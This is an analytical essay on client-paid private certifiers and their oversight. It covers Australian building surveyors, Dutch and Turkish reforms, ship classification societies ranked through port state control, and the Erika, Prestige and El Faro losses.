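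Australia's building ministers commissioned a review after the Grenfell Tower fire. *Building Confidence* (Shergold and Weir, 2018) found that by 2018 private surveyors took part in the vast majority of approvals, and most councils had lost much of their capacity to do the work themselves. Peter Shergold had run the prime minister's department, and Bronwyn Weir was a lawyer who had advised governments and surveyors on building regulation. They held 55 meetings with ministers, regulators and industry bodies, and relied on earlier inquiries for much of the technical evidence. Those inquiries had found serious faults in recent buildings, including combustible cladding, leaks that led to mould, unsound roofs, and badly built fire-resisting walls and floors.

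Shergold and Weir thought that private certification would always carry a significant risk of conflicts of interest. Even where the law makes the owner appoint the surveyor, the builder or designer will influence the choice. Apartment buyers are in an even weaker position because many buy before construction starts, with no say in who inspects the block and no right to oversee the work. They are then left with any faults the surveyor missed.

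FM Global, a commercial property insurer, told the review that the regime had led to complacency and a reluctance to bite "the hand that feeds you". In interviews summarised in Griffith University's *Industry Fact Sheet Building Surveyors*, surveyors said competition pushed them to do, and charge, as little as possible. The fact sheet nevertheless treats poor supervision as the main obstacle to ethical behaviour, because careful surveyors lose money when nobody catches the careless ones.

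Supervision had been very light. Most of the regulators that Shergold and Weir consulted had never audited private surveyors on their own initiative, or had started only in the previous three or four years. Most of the audits covered mainly paperwork. Only two jurisdictions had cancelled any private surveyors' registrations, and both had cancelled few. Australia's experience therefore shows what happens when clients choose their certifiers and regulators seldom check those certifiers. It is weaker evidence against letting clients choose under close supervision.

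Councils complained that they had to fix problems left by bad private surveyors without the money to do it. Surveyors said that when they referred a stubborn builder to the authorities, they sometimes got no response or were investigated themselves. Both complaints are believable, because the surveyor knew the building but the council held the stronger powers.

Changes in construction are the main alternative explanation. The number of apartments built each year in blocks of four or more storeys rose from 30,000 in 2007 to almost 90,000 in 2015. On many of these projects, the developer hired one company to both finish the design and build it at an agreed price. The builder then kept changing the design to save money after the surveyor had approved it. Some surveyors insisted on amended plans, while others let the changes pass or never learned of them. A council inspector would have faced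 the same design changes, and Shergold and Weir warned that an inspector on a single visit cannot see parts of the building that later work has covered.

Public and private inspectors both approved buildings with combustible cladding. In November 2014, fire climbed 13 storeys of the two-year-old Lacrosse building in Melbourne within minutes, and more than 400 people had to leave. A private surveyor had approved the building, which had aluminium panels with a polyethylene core. A council inspector later approved Grenfell Tower, which had the same kind of panels.

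### What Australian governments did next

Shergold and Weir agreed that private certification had made many of the problems worse, but they gave more weight to the lack of cooperation between governments and private surveyors. They said governments could limit the conflict of interest by assigning surveyors to projects from a "cab-rank", stopping one surveyor from handling all three stages of approval, or restricting private surveyors to houses and lower-risk commercial work. They left the choice among these options to each jurisdiction and recommended measures that would work under any of them, including legal controls on conflicts of interest, a binding code of conduct and a duty to report builders who broke the rules.

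The *Building Confidence* report made 24 recommendations for governments to carry out within three years. Seven years later, the Australian Capital Territory, which includes Canberra, had fully carried out eleven and partly carried out nine, according to the ACT Government's *National building confidence report*.

New South Wales acted after two evacuations in Sydney. Residents left Opal Tower, a newly finished block, on Christmas Eve 2018 after cracks appeared in its structure, and residents of the older Mascot Towers had to leave in June 2019. Engineers working for the state government traced the cracks at Opal Tower to faults in structural design and construction. Regardless of who paid him, a certifier who relied on the structural engineer's own calculations could easily have missed the design faults.

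In 2020 the state passed laws requiring designers and builders to declare that their work complies with the building code. The laws also let the state's own inspectors enter apartment projects during construction, order repairs and block occupation certificates. The state kept private certifiers but added public inspection for the buildings that worried people most, which took far fewer staff than taking back the inspection of every house and extension would have. If apartment defects have fallen since, the declarations and the public inspections could each explain it, and neither required the state to stop clients from choosing their own certifiers.

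### The Netherlands and Turkey

The Dutch reform resembles the English system of approved inspectors. For simple buildings such as houses, the client hires a private quality assurer, who assesses the risks in the design, checks the work on site and declares at the end whether the building meets the technical rules. The council no longer examines the technical plans in advance but can still enforce the rules. The reform began in January 2024, so its effects on delays, fees and paperwork can already be judged, but it is too soon to judge its effect on hidden defects. When the first New Zealand owners lodged claims, their homes were on average more than five years old. On that timetable, faults in the first Dutch houses would start to appear around 2030.

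Early Dutch figures could still be useful if they recorded how often assurers refuse to sign and what councils do next. An assurer who never refuses may be working with excellent builders or may be afraid of losing their business. Rechecking the assurer's work would show which is true long before defects became obvious.

Turkey made private inspection compulsory after the 1999 earthquakes, under a 2001 law that covered 19 provinces at first and the whole country from 2011. The landowner signed the contract with the inspection firm, but the builder often arranged it and so could pick a firm that suited him. Since 2019 an electronic system has assigned the firm. The owner still pays the firm but no longer chooses it, which is also what the English panel proposed.

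Sorting the buildings damaged in the February 2023 earthquakes by year of construction cannot isolate the effect of inspection firms. Turkey rewrote its earthquake design rules in the late 1990s and again in 2007, so a block from 2010 differs from one from 1990 in its design and materials as well as in who inspected it. Older concrete has also had longer to decay, and the ground shook harder in some places than in others. The figures are even weaker evidence about electronic assignment, because it began in 2019, the same year as another new set of design rules, and builders had only four years to finish anything under either before the earthquakes.

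The gradual spread of the 2001 law offers a better comparison. Researchers could compare buildings from 2001 to 2010 in provinces that already had compulsory private inspection with those in provinces that did not yet have it, matching them on height, soil and shaking. That would measure what private inspection added to ordinary municipal control. To measure the effect of client choice, they would need to compare inspections just before and just after the 2019 change, using concrete tests and inspection records rather than collapses.

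### Client choice, standards and public capacity

Australian evidence strengthens the English case against letting clients choose their certifiers, because insurers, reviewers and surveyors in Australia independently described the same pressure to please the builder. Most of the evidence is still testimony. New Zealand's experience suggests that banning client choice might help less than expected, since council inspectors there accepted the same product appraisals as their private competitors. Some of those councils may have relaxed their checks to keep clients, but they also had no better guidance on damp than the private certifiers did.

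Vague standards weaken inspectors even when they have no client to please. To reject a wall, an inspector needs to cite the requirement it fails. Under New Zealand's performance-based code, inspectors often couldn't do that for leaks, and a builder with a product appraisal had the stronger argument. Performance-based rules therefore require more expertise from inspectors than a list of approved materials does. New Zealand and Australia both introduced such rules while exposing inspectors to price competition, which gave councils and private firms little reason to pay for that expertise.

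Private certification also tends to reduce the public capacity a government needs to supervise or replace certifiers. Australian councils lost staff and skills as private surveyors took over, and New Zealand's industry warned that some councils could no longer do the job at all. England, already short of inspectors, is in a similar position. A government could keep some of this capacity by reserving a share of inspections for its own staff, or by paying them to recheck the private firms' work.

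## How do classification societies inspect ships for flag states, and who checks them?

Australian regulators seldom rechecked the work of private building surveyors, and in England nobody does so routinely. In shipping, public port officers every day board and re-inspect foreign ships that classification societies have surveyed. Ports in Europe and Canada have published their findings for each society since 1999. These findings are probably the largest set of rechecks on private certifiers anywhere, but they are easy to misread.

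### From insurers' registers to government certificates

The first classification societies arose because marine insurers needed to know which ships were fit to insure. Park traces the oldest to Lloyd's coffee house in London, where shipowners, charterers and others met to exchange information. The Register Society, founded in 1760, published a list of ships as evidence of seaworthiness for underwriters. In 1834 it merged with a rival register set up by shipowners to form what is now Lloyd's Register, which published rules and surveyed ships against them. In France, heavy losses of ships and seafarers bankrupted several insurers in 1821, and Bureau Veritas was founded at the end of that decade. Insurers still rely on the societies' judgement, but shipowners now pay for it.

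Because of their double role, the societies issue two kinds of certificate. The class certificate covers the hull and machinery, while the statutory certificates cover matters such as fire protection, lifeboats, pollution control and how deeply the ship may be loaded. A society often issues both after the same visit.

Most certificates last five years if a surveyor visits every year. Surveyors do a more thorough intermediate survey near the middle of that period. At the renewal survey, they examine the structure closely and measure how much steel has corroded away. They have to examine more on older ships. Surveyors also inspect the bottom of the hull twice in five years, usually in dry dock. The owner maintains the ship between surveys, so a valid certificate can show only that the ship passed its last one.

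### How a flag state authorises a society

Before a flag state delegates surveys to a classification society, it must confirm that the society has the technical and managerial resources to do them. The two then sign an agreement that lists the surveys and certificates the society will handle. The state decides how much to delegate, but governments must keep a few tasks, such as setting the security level for ships and ports. IMO's code also requires the society to run a quality management system that an outside body certifies.

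Twenty-seven European states and the European Commission proposed the code in 2008. According to Park, opponents replied that existing rules were sufficient and that third-party audits of societies could infringe flag states' sovereignty. The draft he examined set mandatory requirements for societies, but its detailed advice on how states should supervise them was not binding.

Flag states' supervision of classification societies was already a weak point. IMO's first 45 audits of member states produced 196 findings on flag state duties, and 42 of these concerned the delegation of inspection work, the second-largest group. Park found that most of the 42 involved either poor oversight of societies or defects in the agreements with them. The audits were voluntary until 2016, so states that had not volunteered may well have been worse.

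The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) also sets common technical requirements for its members and runs its own quality scheme, which outside auditors check. In 2012 its 13 members classed more than 90 per cent of the world's tonnage, but IMO's database listed 81 recognised organisations. Before a member takes over a ship from another member, IACS requires it to make the owner complete any overdue surveys and repairs. This rule makes it harder for owners to shop among members for a lenient certifier, but it does not bind societies outside IACS.

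The European Union went further and limited which societies its members could use. Its 1994 directive stated that many societies were not reliable enough to act for governments. The new criteria excluded societies with fewer than a thousand ships on their books, according to Piniella, Rodríguez-Díaz and colleagues (2015) in *Maritime Transport Safety Control*. Reforms in 2009 created an independent body to certify the societies' quality systems and changed the penalties. A society that loses its EU recognition can still work for flag states outside the EU.

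Shipowners can choose the flag as well as the society. By 2011 ships under a foreign flag made up 71.5 per cent of the world fleet, and Panama's register alone held 21.4 per cent. Panama also authorised many societies, and port authorities had rated three of them low or very low. An owner who found one society too strict could switch to another and keep the Panamanian flag. The register earns fees from the ships it attracts, so it has a reason not to supervise those ships' societies too closely.

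Piniella and colleagues nevertheless found that the five largest registers, which delegate nearly all their certificates, performed better than the average flag state on 18 indicators drawn from an industry table. This is useful evidence that a state can delegate extensively and still have a respectable record. But only six of the indicators come from port inspections. Most of the others measure whether a state ratifies treaties, files reports and attends meetings, which it can do without ever checking a surveyor's work.

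### Inspection by a country the owner did not choose

Eight north European countries agreed in 1978 to inspect foreign ships in their ports (Graziano, *Flag state performance and the implementation of port state control*, 2018). Their agreement was the forerunner of the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), which now covers 28 maritime authorities, although Russia's membership has been suspended since 2022. Neither the shipowner nor the classification society chooses the inspecting officer. In 2025 these authorities carried out 16,474 inspections, detained ships 688 times and banned 19 ships from their ports (Paris MoU, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026).

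The officers choose ships according to risk. Deutsche Flagge's *Ranking* explains that they inspect a ship more often and more thoroughly if its society ranks low. A higher-ranked society therefore saves an owner time in port, which gives owners a commercial reason to accept stricter surveys. English builders have no comparable reason to hire a strict inspector. The inspected ships are not a random sample, however, which complicates any study of the results.

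To rank the societies, the Paris MoU counts only the detentions for which it holds a society responsible. It adds these up over three years and compares the total with what a detention rate of 2 per cent would produce. The upper limit is

upper limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

N is the number of inspections, p is the 2 per cent yardstick (0.02) and z is 1.645. Np is the expected number of detentions at that rate, and the square root measures how far the number would normally vary by chance. With z at 1.645, a society whose true detention rate was 2 per cent would exceed the upper limit only about one time in 20. The 0.5 is a small correction for detentions coming in whole numbers. Subtracting the last two terms instead of adding them gives the lower limit.

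The classification society DNV GL had 5,992 inspections in the Paris MoU's *Recognized Organization performance table 2013-2015*. A 2 per cent detention rate would mean 119.84 detentions. The margin on either side is 0.5 + 1.645 × √(119.84 × 0.98), or 18.33, so the lower limit is about 102 and the upper limit about 138. DNV GL had two detentions.

A society between the two limits gets an "excess factor" between 0 and 1, depending on where it falls. Beyond the limits, the yardstick moves one percentage point at a time, and each step adds or subtracts a whole point. A low score is good, and the best possible is about −2. Ports have used the latest results since 1 July 2026, according to the Paris MoU (2026). The best and worst societies for 2023 to 2025 were:

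| Society | Inspections | Attributed detentions | Rate | Excess factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | −1.89 |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | −1.84 |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | 1.35 |
| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.7% | 1.64 |
| "Other" (pooled) | 342 | 35 | 10.2% | 6.72 |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but the formula is poor at detecting a decline in a big society. The average rate of attributed detentions in 2025 was 0.43 per cent, less than a quarter of the yardstick. DNV's lower limit was 335 detentions, so it could have had more than ten times as many as it did and kept its top rating. The Paris MoU itself reported a "measurable decline" in the quality of certain societies in 2025, yet the ratings hardly changed. Flag states also get good ratings easily, because their yardstick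 is 7 per cent. Panama is on the white list, the best of three, even though port officers detained its ships in 5.9 per cent of inspections, well above the average.

Small societies have the opposite problem, because even a clean record may not earn them the top rating. Indian Register of Shipping complained in *IRS performance under PSC MOUs* (2015) that it was rated "medium" despite having no attributed detentions in 73 inspections. It could not get below its lower limit, which the formula put at −1 detentions. Under the formula, a society needs at least 180 inspections before a clean record can earn the top rating. The Paris MoU seems to have softened this rule since, because its latest table gives the top rating to two societies with no detentions and fewer than 180 inspections. The Paris MoU plans to introduce a new method in July 2027.

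### The detentions that do not count

Port officers hold the classification society responsible for only a minority of detentions. Under the Paris MoU, they do so if the society inspected the ship shortly beforehand or if the fault was obviously present at its last inspection, according to Deutsche Flagge. The Paris MoU's society tables for 2025 add up to 101 such detentions, which is at most 15 per cent of all detentions because one ship may count against two societies. In the same tables, officers attributed 315 of the 4,744 faults serious enough to justify detention to societies, or just under 7 per cent.

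The share was even smaller in Australia, where the maritime safety authority, AMSA, attributed seven of 221 such faults to societies in 2021. Its officers detained 18 ships classed by the American Bureau of Shipping in 384 inspections, but attributed none of the faults to the society. The bureau's failure rate was therefore 4.7 per cent if all detentions are counted, but zero if only those attributed to it are.

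Neither figure measures the quality of the society's surveys. Many ships are detained for problems such as an untrained crew, which may have nothing to do with the surveyor. When a lifeboat engine fails eight months after a survey, a port officer can rarely tell whether the crew neglected it or the surveyor never tried to start it. Such doubtful cases are mostly left out of the society's record. Knowing how soon after a survey ships fail would help. If faults became steadily more common over the months after a survey, poor maintenance would be the likely cause, but a cluster of serious faults in the first few weeks would suggest that the surveyors had missed them.

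The number of faults officers find also depends on what they look for. In autumn 2025 they paid special attention to ballast water systems, which stop ships from carrying living organisms between seas. Recorded ballast water faults rose from 965 in 2024 to 1,591 in 2025, though ships had probably not become that much worse. The campaign also showed the limits of checking documents. Approved plans and certificates were mostly in order, but equipment often did not work properly or crews did not know how to use it, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026).

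Standards also differ between ports, and Graziano argues that reducing a flag state's performance to a ratio of detentions to inspections is too simple. That ratio is too simple for judging classification societies as well. The Paris ports gave the International Register of Shipping their lowest rating for 2009 to 2011, but the Asia-Pacific ports, using their own version of the formula, rated it "medium" for 2010 to 2012. Its ships may have been better in Asia, or the officers there may have been less strict.

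### Weak societies or weak ships?

A low-ranking society may do poor surveys, or it may attract poor ships. In 2025 the Paris ports detained general cargo ships in 6.8 per cent of inspections and container ships in 2.0 per cent. A society whose clients mostly own old cargo ships would look worse than one that classes new container ships, even if its surveyors were just as careful.

Economists have tried to separate these effects with statistical models of inspection records. Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff found that a ship's age, its society and the place of inspection all helped to predict whether officers would detain it. So the society appears to matter even among ships of similar age. But these models can adjust only for what is in the records, which don't include how much an owner spends on maintenance. If careless owners prefer lenient societies, some detentions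 caused by the owners' carelessness will be counted as the society's effect.

Cariou and Wolff have also studied whether inspections lead owners to change flag or society, known in shipping as flag-hopping and class-hopping. This is the closest the sector comes to direct evidence of certifier shopping, but a ship may change society after a detention for several reasons. The owner may leave because the society now insists on expensive repairs, which is certifier shopping. But the society may instead have expelled the ship to protect its ranking, which is what we would want a good society to do, or the owner may have sold the ship to someone who uses a different society. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know who ended the contract and what repairs were outstanding.

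Changes in the rankings over time are harder to interpret because ships move between societies. The International Register of Shipping ranked worst in the Paris table for 2013 to 2015, with 18 detentions attributed to it in 345 inspections. For 2023 to 2025, it had seven in 371. It may have improved its surveys, or its worst clients may have moved to another society, which would improve its ranking without any change in the ships.

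### Have delegated surveys made shipping safer?

Ship losses and large oil spills fell as more of the world's fleet moved to open registers, which accept foreign owners and delegate most of their surveys. Piniella and colleagues compared the trends over about 15 years and reported correlations of around 0.9 for both. They concluded that the fleet's general performance had improved.

Their figures show that shipping became safer, but they provide little evidence about the effect of delegation. The published equation for ship losses gives plausible results only if its variable is the calendar year and its slope is negative, in which case it implies about 129 losses in 2000 and 77 in 2010. The correlation would then show only that losses fell over time. Even a correctly calculated correlation between losses and the share of foreign-flagged ships would have the same weakness, because almost anything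 that grew during those years would correlate with falling losses.

Many other things changed too. Satellite navigation spread, double-hulled tankers replaced single-hulled ones, and new rules required shipping companies to manage safety systematically. Port inspections became more common and better coordinated. The societies also deserve some credit, since their construction rules improved. We can reasonably conclude that extensive private surveying did not prevent a large improvement in safety, but we can't tell whether losses would have fallen faster if flag states had used their own surveyors.

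By Park's count, the share of detentions attributed to societies also fell, from 24 per cent in 1999 to 13 per cent in 2011. This is better evidence about the societies, although officers may have become more cautious about assigning blame. But the overall detention rate rose from 4.03 per cent in 2024 to 4.18 per cent in 2025, and the Paris MoU could not identify any one type of fault as the main cause.

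### The tankers that societies dropped

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, IACS ended the membership of the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping, and leading Western societies stopped serving Russian owners. As governments sanctioned individual tankers over the following years, societies generally withdrew class from them because serving them could have brought penalties. Private certifiers can evidently drop paying clients quickly when the legal risk is great enough.

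But a tanker that loses its class can keep sailing, with fewer competent people examining it, if its owner finds a less demanding society and a flag state that accepts that society's certificates. A certifier's refusal protects the public only if somebody stops uncertified ships from trading. Withdrawing class may even have made sanctioned tankers less safe, because they were often old and lost the surveyors most likely to find their faults.

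The Paris tables suggest that the weakest part of the market has become much worse, although they don't show how much of this is due to sanctions. The pooled "Other" row had four attributed detentions in 348 inspections in 2013 to 2015, and 35 in 342 ten years later. In 2025 alone, officers attributed 70 serious faults to the organisations in this row, which had issued 742 of the certificates covered. They attributed seven to the American Bureau of Shipping, which had issued 21,252. The organisations in the pool may differ considerably between periods, so the same group has not necessarily got worse.

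Some owners use forged papers instead of hiring a society. Maritime Professional reported that the Paris committee discussed the growing number of ships with fraudulent registrations and certificates in May 2026, and that it is preparing guidance for officers who suspect this kind of fraud. Forgeries also weaken the ranking system, because no society's record suffers when a ship that no real society surveyed fails an inspection.

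The greater problem is that many of these ships never come in for inspection. Owners cannot choose which officer boards their ships in Rotterdam, but they can unload elsewhere, and the Paris MoU warns that substandard ships now pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at their ports. This distorts the inspection statistics. The Russian register, for example, had 3,704 Paris MoU inspections in 2013 to 2015 but only 146 in 2023 to 2025. None of the 146 led to a detention attributed to it, so it is now one of the two small societies with a top rating. Its remaining clients' ships may be well run, but the rating does not reflect the condition of ships that stay away.

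## What did the Erika, Prestige and El Faro sinkings show about delegated surveys?

Port officers recheck much of a classification society's work, but they seldom climb into a ship's ballast tanks, which a tanker fills with seawater to stay stable when it has no cargo. The Erika broke up off Brittany in 1999 because of corrosion in a ballast tank. When the Prestige was lost off Spain in 2002, its hull probably failed first at a ballast tank too. Both tankers had valid certificates from members of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). The El Faro, an American cargo ship, sank in a hurricane in 2015, and the investigation grew to cover the US Coast Guard's practice of letting societies inspect ships on its behalf.

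### The Erika's surveyors saw the corrosion

The Erika, a 24-year-old Maltese-flagged tanker, left Dunkirk for Italy with about 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil and broke in two on 12 December 1999. Rescuers saved the whole crew, but the oil fouled several hundred kilometres of coast. The *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*, by France's commission of enquiry into accidents at sea (CPEM), traces the ship's history.

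The Erika had sailed under eight names and three flags, and RINA of Italy was its fourth classification society. The third, Bureau Veritas, had recorded extensive corrosion in 1993, and in April 1997 it found the No. 2 ballast tanks, one on each side of the ship, in unacceptable condition. RINA examined the ship in Turkey in February 1998, before deciding whether to accept it. The report described cracked frames in the same tanks, badly corroded ladders that made inspection difficult, and deck plating that had lost between 18 and 68 per cent of its thickness. RINA would not accept the ship without major repairs, and the ship's manager dropped a plan to transfer it that March.

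The Erika's Bureau Veritas certificate was due to expire on 4 June, and the society issued a provisional one for the voyage to a shipyard in Montenegro, where RINA took over the ship's classification. The yard replaced about 100 tonnes of steel. A contractor measured the hull's thickness at some 7,000 points, which CPEM thought too few for a ship of that size. RINA completed the ship's five-yearly survey in August 1998 and gave it RINA's highest class.

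RINA had turned the ship away four months earlier and the owner then paid for repairs, so this was not a simple case of certifier shopping. But the move meant that Bureau Veritas, which had followed the corrosion for five years, did not judge whether the repairs were good enough. CPEM saw a risk that so many changes of society and manager had interrupted the ship's maintenance.

RINA last surveyed the Erika at Augusta in Sicily from 22 to 24 November 1999, a week after the period that IACS rules allowed. The surveyor inspected the ballast tanks and saw that stiffeners under the deck had thinned, but nobody measured them. RINA asked for measurements before January and let the ship sail. A contractor came aboard at Cartagena but put off the work because he lacked some equipment, and nobody came at the next two ports. The ship sank 18 days after the survey ended. The Motorship's *Erika loss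 raises questions* asked whether she should have kept trading before anyone took the measurements.

The surveyor found the problem but did not treat it as urgent. CPEM remarked that such requests were more worrying because they normally went beyond a simple annual survey. It also wrote that the "socio-economic context" of this kind of shipping limited what classification societies could do. That fits the usual complaint about client-paid certifiers, but it is not evidence that anyone pressed this surveyor to be lenient.

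### Fifteen inspections that missed the tanks

Many other people inspected the Erika. Port officers boarded her eight times between April 1996 and November 1999 and detained her twice. Oil companies, which inspect tankers before they hire them, examined her seven times in her last year or so. According to CPEM, none of the port officers thoroughly inspected her internal structure, and none of the oil companies' inspectors examined the ballast tanks. They usually came while the ship was loading or unloading, when it was hard to enter the tanks, so they relied on documents and what her captains told them.

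In May 1999, officers in Sardinia checked only the Erika's certificates but recorded an "extended" inspection. That reduced the ship's priority for further inspection, although Norwegian officers had asked for it to be prioritised after finding 11 faults a year earlier. A service company hired to inspect the ship for Malta came on the same day as the Sardinian officers, and the shipowners paid it.

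So the Erika had many inspections but very few independent examinations of the part that failed. BP's inspector noticed from the paperwork that steel in the No. 2 tanks had lost up to 26 per cent of its thickness, and BP refused to approve the ship until the owner corrected a list of faults. Repsol approved it ten days later. The pilot who took the ship out of Dunkirk thought it looked newer than it was, and CPEM later found that coats of paint had covered deep corrosion pits.

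CPEM concluded that corrosion had breached the wall between a cargo tank and the No. 2 starboard ballast tank. Oil poured through and made the ship lean, the side plating tore away some hours later, and she broke in two. CPEM did not think bad loading had contributed, and thought the captain had made the right decisions with the information he had. ITIC's *Erika* reports that experts appointed by the French courts also blamed corrosion in those tanks.

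RINA put more weight on the final hours. According to MarineLink's *RINA Report Deflects Sole Blame In Ship's Loss*, RINA's own investigation found that a crack low in the hull had been "misjudged and mishandled" for 18 hours. Even if better handling could have saved the ship, a vessel in RINA's highest class should not have cracked in weather that CPEM called not uncommon for the Bay of Biscay in December.

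The Erika was one of eight ships built to the same design, and most of them had structural problems at some point. IACS members classed all eight, but CPEM found that they did not share information about them. A surveyor who knew about the sister ships' problems would have had more reason to worry about a thinning deck.

### The Prestige's tank that nobody had to inspect

The Prestige was 26 years old, flew the Bahamian flag and carried almost 77,000 tonnes of fuel oil. On 13 November 2002 a large wave struck her off Cape Finisterre, and water flooded two empty tanks on her starboard side. Tugs towed her for several days before she broke in two and sank on 19 November. The Bahamas Maritime Authority examined her surveys in detail in its *Report of the investigation into the loss of the Bahamian registered tanker* (2004).

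The American Bureau of Shipping had carried out the Prestige's last five-yearly survey at Guangzhou in the spring of 2001. According to The Motorship's *Timeline to disaster*, the yard replaced about 362 tonnes of steel. Most of it went into the No. 3 wing tanks, where the hull later failed. Workers had replaced many of the same frames in 1996. As was normal practice, nobody recorded the thickness of the steel removed in 2001, so investigators could not calculate how fast those frames had corroded since 1996.

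At the Bureau's next annual survey, in Dubai in May 2002, the surveyor did not enter any ballast tanks. A rule in force since July 2001 required surveyors to enter any ballast tank beside a cargo tank with heating at every annual survey. The surveyor understood from the captain that the ship had no heating, perhaps because of a language problem, but it did. He also relied on his memory of a visit in 2000 instead of consulting the survey file on board.

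That mistake concerned the No. 2 tanks, next to No. 3, the tank that probably failed first. The rules did not require the surveyor to enter No. 3, because the society had classed it as a cargo tank. It had been a ballast tank until March 2001 and had carried cargo only once since then. If it had still been classed as a ballast tank, the rules would have required a yearly examination because its steel was bare.

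The Bahamas authority nonetheless judged that the surveys were properly done and that the lapses had no significant link to the loss. IACS auditors had reached a similar view. Both had a stake in the finding, since the Bahamas had delegated statutory work to the Bureau and the Bureau belonged to IACS. But observers from IMO, the European Commission and the tanker owners' association attended the IACS audit, and none dissented.

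### Why the cause of the Prestige's failure matters

Investigators never agreed on what had weakened the Prestige, and the main theories lead to different judgments of her surveyors. French investigators tentatively suggested that a corroded wall between the two tanks had collapsed, in which case the surveyors at Guangzhou may have missed something. The Bahamas authority replied that the yard had renewed the upper two-thirds of that wall in 2001, and that the damage seemed to have started further towards the stern.

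The American Bureau of Shipping thought it more likely that another ship had damaged the hull. After its last survey, the Prestige had spent 131 days at St Petersburg storing oil, with barges and tankers coming alongside. If one of them caused the damage, the surveyors would not be to blame at all. The Bureau admitted, in a report quoted by MarineLink, that it had no evidence of such damage, though a sister ship had suffered something similar in 1989. Nobody at St Petersburg reported any damage, and the Prestige's captain made no formal protest.

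The Bahamas authority could not rule out either explanation. It also listed metal fatigue, general corrosion, and stress where new steel met old as possible causes, and thought a combination was most likely. The Prestige lay in about 3,600 metres of water, while the Erika lay at about 120 metres, where investigators could recover pieces and measure them.

Much of the pollution may have resulted from Spain's handling of the damaged ship rather than from the first breach. Spain refused her shelter and ordered her out to sea. It also delayed the salvage team by more than eight hours, and the team's leader believed sheltered water was the ship's only chance. Spanish officials expected much of the oil to solidify if she sank in deep water, but they had the wrong figure for the temperature at which it stopped flowing. They also feared for the coast and doubted she could safely enter a port in that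 weather. The Bahamas authority criticised these decisions sharply, though it had reason to prefer an account that blamed others for the disaster.

### What Europe changed

The European Union passed its first package of reforms in 2001, which addressed some of the Erika's problems. When a ship changed classification societies, the old society had to hand over the ship's complete survey history, and the new one had to enforce a rule on overdue surveys like IACS's. Port officers had to inspect older tankers more thoroughly, including at least one ballast tank. In 2002 the EU created the European Maritime Safety Agency, whose staff inspect the societies that member states may use.

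Other measures relied less on surveyors. The EU brought forward the phase-out of single-hulled tankers after the Erika and again after the Prestige, when it also banned them from carrying heavy oil to or from its ports. A double hull protects the cargo if the outer plating fails, but it creates more enclosed ballast space that can corrode, so surveyors still have to inspect it from inside. A directive passed five months before the Prestige broke up required member states to plan for sheltering damaged ships, but most had not yet carried it out.

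RINA reacted faster than governments. By the end of March 2000, new checks had led it to withdraw class from 22 ships whose owners could not or would not meet its standards, according to MarineLink's *RINA Strikes 22 Ships From Register* (2000). Six were oil tankers more than 25 years old. The withdrawals suggest that the Erika was not the only doubtful ship classed by RINA. But RINA may have raised its standards under intense criticism, in which case some of the 22 would have been acceptable under the old ones.

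### The El Faro and the Coast Guard's retreat from inspection

The El Faro sank near the Bahamas on 1 October 2015 while sailing from Florida to Puerto Rico, and all 33 people aboard died. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the captain had failed to avoid Hurricane Joaquin despite many chances, as gCaptain's *NTSB Determines Probable Cause of El Faro Sinking* reported. The Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation blamed the captain and the shipping company too, but it also examined who had been inspecting the ship.

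American shipowners had long complained that they paid for two similar sets of inspections, one by the Coast Guard and one by their classification society. The Coast Guard began the Alternate Compliance Program in 1995, partly at their request, according to gCaptain's *El Faro MBI Report Heavy Blame Light Penalty*. Owners who joined could have the society's surveys count for both. The society checked the ship against its own rules, the international conventions, and a supplement of American requirements that went beyond them. The Coast Guard still issued the ship's certificate of inspection and was supposed to supervise the society. Six societies eventually took part. The program was similar to the English arrangement for building control.

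The El Faro joined the Coast Guard's Alternate Compliance Program in February 2006, with the American Bureau of Shipping as its classification society. When the ship sank, the supplement listing US requirements missing from the society's own rules was more than four years old. Coast Guard inspectors and the society's surveyors rarely went aboard together, MarineLink reported, so the Coast Guard had little chance to watch the surveyors work.

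The Marine Board visited El Faro's sister ship, El Yunque, and became so concerned about the surveys of both ships and several others that it widened its investigation to the entire programme, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Steam Ship El Faro*. The Coast Guard's travelling inspectors, its most experienced, rechecked some of the ships that societies had passed and found that several had been sailing in poor condition for long periods. MarineLink adds that nobody had held the societies or their surveyors to account for substandard inspections. The board called for a "seminal change" in how the Coast Guard ran the programme, as quoted in The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Releases Final Report on El Faro Tragedy*. Yet it recommended penalties only against the ship's operator, not against staff at the Bureau or the Coast Guard.

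The programme's part in the sinking itself is less certain. The Marine Board treated its failings as a contributing factor but not the direct cause. NTSB (2017) discussed the programme outside its main list of safety problems and did not think the condition of the ship's machinery had played a part. However, water got in through ventilation openings, which a surveyor can check. Even a sound ship might have sunk after losing propulsion close to the centre of a hurricane, as El Faro did.

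### What Congress and the Coast Guard did

The Coast Guard's commandant, Admiral Paul Zukunft, accepted in his final memo that the service had failed to oversee the classification society adequately and had let its own expertise decline. But it could not simply take the work back, and he wrote that third-party programmes had gone from "an option to a necessity" for both the service and the industry. Australian councils lost their building inspectors in much the same way.

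In 2018 Congress required the Coast Guard to maintain an office of inspectors, investigators and auditors with authority to examine all the work that classification societies do on its behalf. The Coast Guard also had to publish detention rates for American ships each year and name any society that had missed a major fault, if the Coast Guard later took action against the ship over that fault. These reports are a useful check on the societies' work, but they also need to include the number of ships rechecked.

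The new office needs experienced marine inspectors. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Coast Guard had long struggled to retain enough of them.

### Counting the ships that did not sink

Zukunft declined to condemn delegation as a whole, and he cited an earlier commandant who had done the same after the coal ship Marine Electric sank off Virginia in 1983, killing 31 people. Penobscot Bay Pilot quotes Zukunft as saying that the poor surveys of that ship could not justify condemning the entire system, and that "the same is true in this case". His reasoning is sound, but the Coast Guard had had more than 30 years to find out how typical such surveys were.

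The sinking of the Marine Electric also makes it harder to blame private surveyors alone. The ship sank 12 years before the Alternate Compliance Program began, when the Coast Guard still inspected such ships itself, and Coast Guard inspectors had passed the ship too.

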